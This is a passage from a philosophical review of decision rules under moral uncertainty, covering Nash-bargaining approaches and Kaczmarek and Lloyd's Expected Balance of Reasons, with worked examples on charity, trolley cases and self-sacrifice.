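For Procreation, let f, c and m be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, so that f + c + m = 1. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these scores for total utilitarianism and anti-natalism:

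CW1 = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW2 = −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, f and c are both 0.5, and each theory scores the outcome at 0. The representatives therefore maximise CW1 × CW2, which multiplies out to:

9m² − 100(f − c)²

The first term grows as more money goes to nets, and the second can only lower the total, so the best choice is m = 1, with all the money going to nets. Each theory scores this result at 3.

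Unequal credences would change the deal because they change what each side gets without one. If Jane had 70% credence in total utilitarianism, its representative could get a score of 4 by refusing to bargain (10 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3), and so would reject a deal that put everything into nets. The Nash solution would then give about 66% to nets and 34% to fertility. When money is divisible, both sides can gain by moving equal amounts out of the two programmes that cancel each other out, even if one representative is much richer. Plant had suggested that such a representative might refuse to trade at all.

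The split also depends on how Jane counts her theories. Suppose her 50% credence in total utilitarianism is spread equally over three versions that agree about this choice. If each version has its own representative, the product includes the utilitarian gain three times, and about 7% of the money moves from nets to fertility even though her beliefs about births haven't changed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version avoids this by giving each bargainer a weight equal to Jane's credence in the theory it represents. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted rule and call the difference unimportant for their purposes.

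Scale invariance also helps protect MMT from fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of enormous value to a certainty of modest value. In the example Lives or Souls, a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child's life. According to a religion you think is almost certainly false, giving to the Against Hell Foundation instead would save a soul, which is worth astronomically more. Under MEC, you should donate to the Against Hell Foundation if the stakes are high enough according to the religion.

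Under MMT, raising the stakes has no such effect. If all of anti-natalism's scores are multiplied by ten, CW2 becomes −100f + 100c + 30m. (One line of the published derivation has 30m where it should have 3m.) The product is then ten times as large for every possible division of the money, so the same division still has the largest product. The same is true if the scores are multiplied by a billion. If the representatives in Lives or Souls make no deal, someone with 0.1% credence in the religion gives it one dollar in every thousand. MMT is similarly lenient about personal spending, since a theory's share need not be given away if the theory permits keeping it.

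Plant argued that fanaticism is worse when the uncertainty is moral. To him, it doesn't seem a mistake to choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives over saving one life for certain. But it does seem a mistake to convert someone to a religion because it says a soul is worth a billion lives, when it has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

One objection to bargaining models is that they ignore scale. Lloyd considered someone who moves her credence from one theory to another that is identical except that everything matters a hundred times more. Under MEC the new theory has far more influence than the old one, but in a bargaining model it has the same influence. He replied that it makes no sense to compare stakes across theories. He and Kaczmarek treat the remark about animal rights in their joint paper as such a comparison, but on this view it means only that killing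 animals is closer to some benchmark, such as killing humans. MMT can be right even if such comparisons are possible, but its defenders would then have to explain why the comparisons should carry no weight.

MMT also still needs a scale within each theory, because the Nash formula uses the size of the gap between options. A theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden does not obviously have such a scale, yet Kaczmarek and colleagues used a theory of this kind in arguing against MEC. They describe the restriction to theories with a scale as a simplification. Lloyd had avoided this restriction in 2022 with a different bargaining rule that depends only on how high each representative ranks a deal among the acceptable ones.

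In their 2022 papers, Plant and Lloyd disagreed about moral learning, which the joint paper doesn't discuss. Plant worried that a representative who expected to lose credence would oppose further study of ethics. Kaczmarek suggested to him that representatives would also want factual information that might persuade the others. Lloyd thought that each representative, being certain of her own theory, would expect a reliable inquiry to vindicate that theory and would be willing to help pay for the inquiry.

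### All-or-nothing choices

When the resources cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket instead. Her chance of deciding what to do equals the credence in her theory, and the representatives may make contracts before the draw. In Mining Safari, without a contract, the draw is a coin toss between blocking A and blocking B. Singer's representative expects a score of 15 from the toss, and Kagan's expects 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8, so they agree to block neither, whoever wins.

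In Trolley the representatives cannot agree, because one wants George pushed and the other wants him left alone. The lottery leaves a 10% chance that you push him to his death, although you are 90% sure that this would be wrong. One of the three philosophers finds this result plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

They therefore offer a second version, without the draw. The representatives bargain as if a lottery were coming, and you then do whatever would have been most likely to win, so George is safe. They leave open which version is better, but dropping the draw has a serious drawback. When no deal is possible, you choose the option with the most credence behind it, however much is at stake on the other side. If you have 51% credence in a theory that slightly favours pushing George and 49% in one on which pushing him is murder, you push him. Simply following the theory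 you find most likely has the same defect. A representative who cared intensely about George could offer concessions on another decision in return for his life, but only if the representatives bargain over both decisions together.

### How much to bargain over at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection concerns this grouping of decisions. In their case Two Binary Choices, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is torn equally between two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

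If Jenny takes the choices separately, the representatives have nothing to trade, and each choice is a 50–50 draw. Any of the four combinations could then be permissible, including killing the one person and funding the homeless, which denies both representatives what they care about most. If she takes the choices together, each representative gives way on the choice she cares about less, so Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If each representative values the choice she cares about more at 10 points and the other at 1, a single draw for control of both choices gives each 5.5 points on average, while the deal gives each 10.

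Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. The verdict depends on how much we include in the decision, and any boundary short of a complete plan for the rest of Jenny's life seems arbitrary to them. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now, a view they call decisionism. Hardly anyone can decide now on a plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone can decide what to do about two choices. So Jenny should consider her two choices together, and MMT then gives what they regard as the right answer.

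That works for Jenny because she faces both choices at once. Decisionism's implications are less clear when choices are spread over time. Its defenders do not say what it takes to be able to decide on a plan. This matters because someone who can settle ten years of donations in advance has more to bargain over than someone with the same beliefs who can only plan a month ahead, so MMT could imply that they should make different donations today. Decisionism also leaves unclear whether a utilitarian representative who gives way on a choice this year should get anything in return next year.

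Lloyd had dealt with this in 2022 by letting representatives make contracts about future choices. In one of his examples, a person has 100 units of a resource to spend now and another 100 later, and each of her two theories gives more weight to a different date. Splitting the resource between the theories both times gives each a score of 750. Following each theory on the date it gives more weight raises both scores to 1,100. When a person's credences change, Lloyd would recalculate the contracts as if she had always had her present credences, so earlier contracts would not give any influence to a theory she has abandoned. This removes the need to decide where one choice ends and the next begins, but it requires a forecast of every moral choice she might face. Decisionism is much easier to apply, but a donor who makes grants every year would still need to know whether last year's concessions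 count.

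## Does moral uncertainty leave room to put one's own interests first?

Suppose you can spend $500 on a television or give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. You think keeping the money is probably permissible, but you have some credence in a theory on which it is wrong. In *Rejecting Supererogationism*, Tarsney (2018) argued that rationality requires you to give, because on every theory you take seriously you have at least as much reason to give as to buy the television, and on one of them you have more. Decision theorists call this dominance. If giving does dominate buying, even a tiny credence in the demanding theory is enough to make giving rationally required.

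Tarsney adapted the argument from Jacob Ross, who had used it against moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Ross argued that someone who is 99% sure of nihilism should still follow the ordinary moral theory she thinks has a 1% chance of being true, because nihilism gives her no reason to do anything different. Applied to charity, the argument would require a donor to keep giving until she began to doubt that giving another dollar was for the best, all things considered.

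In "Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options", Kaczmarek and Lloyd argue that you may still be free to buy the television. They want a rule for morally uncertain people that allows agent-centred options, which are permissions to favour one's own interests over a better overall outcome. Such a rule would also allow for supererogatory acts, which are good beyond what duty requires. (Citation data for Greaves and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* date Kaczmarek and Lloyd's article to 2025, but its volume number is unconfirmed.)

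### Why MEC rarely leaves a choice

Their main example is Self Sacrifice. A runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless you stop it with your legs, which would be destroyed. You are confident in a version of common-sense morality on which saving the five would go beyond your duty, but you have some credence in a theory that requires it.

MEC needs a single score for each option on each theory. If rescuing the five scores at least as high as refusing on common sense, MEC requires you to lose your legs, because rescuing scores higher on the demanding theory. If refusing scores higher on common sense, because of your interest in keeping your legs, the answer depends on the score differences and your credence in each theory. Suppose refusing is 3 points better than rescuing on common sense and 6 points worse on the demanding theory. With 66% credence in common sense, you must sacrifice your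 legs, and with 67%, you must not. You have a free choice only at exactly two-thirds, where the expected scores tie.

In *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness*, Sung makes a similar objection to MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who count a person's own interests to make MEC less demanding. If your interests carry enough weight that you don't have to die to save two strangers in a burning building, then MEC also forbids you from doing so. This seems wrong, because we don't usually think a person's own interests can make her heroism impermissible.

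### Reasons that permit without requiring

Kaczmarek and Lloyd think the mistake is to measure a reason's strength with one number. They distinguish a reason's requiring strength, how far it counts towards making an act obligatory, from its justifying strength, how far it counts towards making the act permissible. Tucker (2022), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, calls the simpler view Single Scale. On that view, a reason can help to justify an act only to the extent that it also helps to require it.

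Kaczmarek and Lloyd use a theory by the philosopher Daniel Muñoz to show how the two strengths can differ. You have a right that other people not throw your body in front of trolleys. Muñoz argues that you hold the same right against yourself, but that you waive it whenever you willingly harm yourself, so it never obliges you to keep your legs. But if someone asks why you let the five die, you can answer that it is your body and you were not willing to harm it. The right is a pure justifier because it helps to defend a refusal but does nothing to require one. Kaczmarek and Lloyd need only the claim that a reasonable person could have some credence in Muñoz's theory, and they do not defend the theory itself.

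They give the reason to save each stranger a strength of 1. On Muñoz's view, they suppose, refusing has a justifying strength of 10, so it would take about ten people on the track to oblige you to give up your legs. Your interest in keeping your legs also gives refusing a small requiring strength of 0.5. On Peter Singer's utilitarianism the two strengths never differ. With 50% credence in each view, the strengths are:

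| Option | Muñoz: requiring | Muñoz: justifying | Singer: requiring | Singer: justifying | Expected requiring | Expected justifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Rescue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Their rule, Expected Balance of Reasons (EBR), compares the last two columns. An option is appropriate if and only if the expected justifying strength of the reasons for it is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of the reasons for each alternative. Refusing passes because 5.25 is more than 5, and rescuing passes because 5 is more than 0.5, so you may do either. Rescuing is still better in one way, because the requiring reasons favour it, and Kaczmarek and Lloyd call it "super-appropriate".

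If eight people are on the track, the requiring strength of rescuing rises to 8 while the justifying strength of refusing stays at 5.25, so you must save them. The permission also depends on how confident you are in Muñoz's view. If your credence in it is p, you may refuse to save five people as long as:

10p + 0.5(1 − p) ≥ 5

This holds when p is at least 4.5/9.5, or about 47%. For eight people, you would need about 79%.

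Measuring reasons in two ways also answers an objection to MEC that Hedden raises in *Does MITE Make Right?*. You may give $1,000 to charity or save it, but if you give, you should send it online rather than by post, which is slower and no easier. If saving the money scores the same as each way of giving, the two ways of giving must score the same as each other, so using the post isn't wrong. Suppose instead that the requiring and justifying strengths are both 5 for giving online and both 4 for giving by post, while saving has a requiring strength of 0 and a justifying strength of 10. You may then save or give online, but not give by post when you could give online.

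The same approach could permit you to buy the television, depending on how strongly the more lenient theory justifies it and how likely you think that theory is. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that Tarsney assumes reasons have only one kind of strength. This is not quite fair, because Tarsney discusses both justifying and requiring strength. He argues that the distinction explains how the better-supported act can be optional, but does not reduce the support for that act. He considers it a basic conceptual truth that rationality requires you to do whatever you have most reason to do, given your beliefs. Kaczmarek and Lloyd must deny this, because EBR sometimes permits an option that the balance of requiring reasons opposes.

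Tarsney also argues that morality may have to make allowances for human weakness, but standards of rationality need not. EBR can be defended well against this objection, because any extra freedom it gives someone, compared with MEC, comes from her own moral beliefs. If she has no credence in any theory that separates the two strengths, EBR and MEC have exactly the same implications for her.

### Two rival rules

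Kaczmarek and Lloyd also consider simpler ways of extending MEC, such as maximising expected requiring strength and ignoring justifying strength. In Self Sacrifice, you would then have to save the five, because doing so has an expected requiring strength of 5, against 0.5 for the alternative. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object, persuasively, that this rule eliminates supererogation even when you have no doubt about what morality permits. If you are certain that two acts are permissible and that one of them is supererogatory, the rule still requires you to do the supererogatory one.

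The other rival is to minimise expected wrongfulness. A permissible act has a wrongfulness of 0. The wrongfulness of an impermissible act is the gap between its justifying strength and the requiring strength of the best-supported alternative. Refusing to save the five has a wrongfulness of 0 on Muñoz's view and 4.5 on Singer's, for an average of 2.25, while rescuing them is permissible on both views. So you must rescue them, however small your credence in Singer's view. This rule therefore leads back to Tarsney's conclusion about the $500.

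Kaczmarek and Lloyd's counterexample has two options and two equally likely theories. On one theory, both options are permissible, but the requiring reasons favour A by 20 to 0. On the other, B is obligatory, but the requiring reasons favour it by only 11 to 10. Minimising expected wrongfulness requires B, although A's expected requiring strength is 15 and B's is only 5.5. EBR permits either option.

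A defender of the rival rule could accept this result, since B is certain to be permissible and A might be wrong. On Muñoz's view, your defence for refusing to save the five is 5 units stronger than it needs to be, and on Singer's view it is 4.5 units too weak. Under EBR the surplus makes up for the shortfall, but under the rival rule the surplus doesn't count. In the flooded mine, averaging makes sense because the extra lives you save if you guess right are a real gain. It is less clear what you gain from having more justification than you need. If Singer's view is correct, you have no right that justifies refusing, however strong that right would have been if Muñoz's view were correct.

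Kaczmarek and Lloyd argue that EBR has the more natural structure because it applies the same test to expected strengths that we already apply to actual strengths within a single theory. This is a reason to consider both kinds of strength, but it doesn't show that a surplus on one theory should cancel a shortfall on another.

### What EBR costs

Under EBR, an act can be appropriate even when you know it is wrong. In one of Kaczmarek and Lloyd's cases, one theory requires option D and an equally likely theory requires option F, each with a strength of 10. Option E has no requiring strength on either theory but a justifying strength of 6 on both. E is impermissible whichever theory is true, because 6 is less than 10. But the expected requiring strengths of D and F are 5 each, which is less than 6, so E is appropriate under EBR.

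They compare this to hedging, as when following MEC means choosing an option that is sure to be second best. The comparison is weak, because that option was nearly the best on both theories, whereas nothing counts towards requiring E on either theory. They add that D and F are super-appropriate and so better than E. But the example doesn't support minimising expected wrongfulness, because that rule makes E compulsory, since E's wrongfulness is certain to be 4 while D and F average 5. Maximising expected requiring strength does rule E out.

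A more serious problem is that EBR can be far too permissive. Suppose that on both of your theories, the requiring strength is 10 for option J and −100 for option K. You have 99.9% credence in a theory that gives K no justifying strength. The other theory gives it 100,000, so its expected justifying strength is 100 and K is appropriate under EBR. This could happen if K created many happy people and one miserable one. On a view developed by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, the happiness of new people can justify creating them but can never require it.

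Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that avoiding this result may lead to equally implausible ones, and that the fault may lie with the person's unusual beliefs. They also call K "suber-appropriate", meaning allowed but much worse than J. That label doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether she may choose K, which both rival rules forbid.

The beliefs can also be common ones. Many people think that nobody ever has to give up her legs for strangers, however many lives it would save. If refusing has unlimited justifying strength on that view, any credence in it would make refusing appropriate, no matter how many people were on the track. Even if refusing has a justifying strength of only 100, you would need less than 5% credence in the view for it to be appropriate to refuse to save five people. Almost anything can then be excused on the basis of a small credence in a lenient theory, much as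 it can be required on the basis of a small credence in a strict one under Tarsney's argument.

EBR also shares MEC's fanaticism. Suppose option G is worth 10 on both theories. Option H is worth −100 on one theory, in which you have 99.9% credence, and 1,000,000 on the other. The expected value of H is 900.1, so you must choose H even though you are almost certain that it is terrible.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd have a stronger defence here, because every way of avoiding fanaticism has problems of its own. Nick Beckstead and Thomas argue that a rule that avoids fanaticism must either let people pass up enormous potential gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or allow that one option can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. Hayden Wilkinson argues that such a rule would sometimes make our decisions depend on how uncertain we are about how much value there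 was in ancient Egypt. But neither argument addresses Plant's point that fanaticism seems worse when the uncertainty is moral.

Unlike MMT, EBR has to compare stakes between theories, and Hedden doubts that we can. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total utilitarians favour it and average utilitarians oppose it. If we use total happiness as one theory's score and average happiness as the other's, MEC favours the policy unless your credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. We could multiply the average view's scores by a large number, but then the average view would win whenever the increase in population was small enough. Nothing in either theory determines the right multiplier.

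Kaczmarek and Lloyd blame averagism, which they find absurd in itself. But Hedden objects that any exchange rate between theories would be arbitrary, and rejecting one strange theory does not supply a rate for the rest. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's everyday examples, such as the one about killing animals, show that some comparisons between theories make sense, but EBR requires precise ones. For example, if a unit of strength on Singer's view were worth a fifth more than a unit on Muñoz's, the requiring strength of saving the five would average 5.5 and the justifying strength of refusing would average 5.3, so you would have to give up your legs.

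For theories that share no scale, Kaczmarek and Lloyd suggest adapting methods that other philosophers have proposed for MEC. One converts each theory's ranking into points, and another rescales the theories' scores so that they vary by the same amount. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that both methods can recommend a series of choices that every theory you find at all plausible rates as worse than the opposite choices. Côté (2023) goes further in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, arguing that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. If he is right, the expected strengths in EBR are probably undefined too. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's best reply is their most modest one, that a rule is still progress even if it works only for comparable theories.

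### Other ways to make room

No detailed published response to EBR has turned up. Sung mentions it in a footnote as a rival to her own proposal, Discretionary MEC, which lets each person decide how much weight to give their own interests, from none up to a maximum. An act is permissible if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness at one or more weights in that range. Horton and Ross (the same Ross whose argument Tarsney borrowed) propose something similar in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*. They count an option as permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to preferences that a person may permissibly have.

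Sung's rule is easier to apply than EBR because it needs no separate scale for justifying strength. But it lets you refuse to save the five only if your interests, at their maximum weight, outweigh the expected reasons to save them. EBR can permit the refusal even if your interest in keeping your legs is small compared with those reasons, because your right to refuse may be much stronger than that interest.

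Both proposals have trouble with heroic acts that do more harm than good. Sung describes someone who could run into a burning building to save a stranger from losing both legs, but would suffer even worse injuries herself. Utilitarianism forbids this, so if the rescuer has any credence in it, Sung's rule may forbid the rescue too, even if she gives her own interests no weight. Sung suggests that some credence in a theory that counts only other people's welfare could offset this.

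Kaczmarek and Lloyd write that on Muñoz's view you may give up your legs just to save a stranger's finger. But in their own example, keeping your legs has a requiring strength of 0.5, half that of saving a life, and saving a finger could hardly have a justifying strength that high. By their test, the sacrifice would be wrong even for someone certain of Muñoz's view, unless they count her willingness to make it as a justification in its own right.
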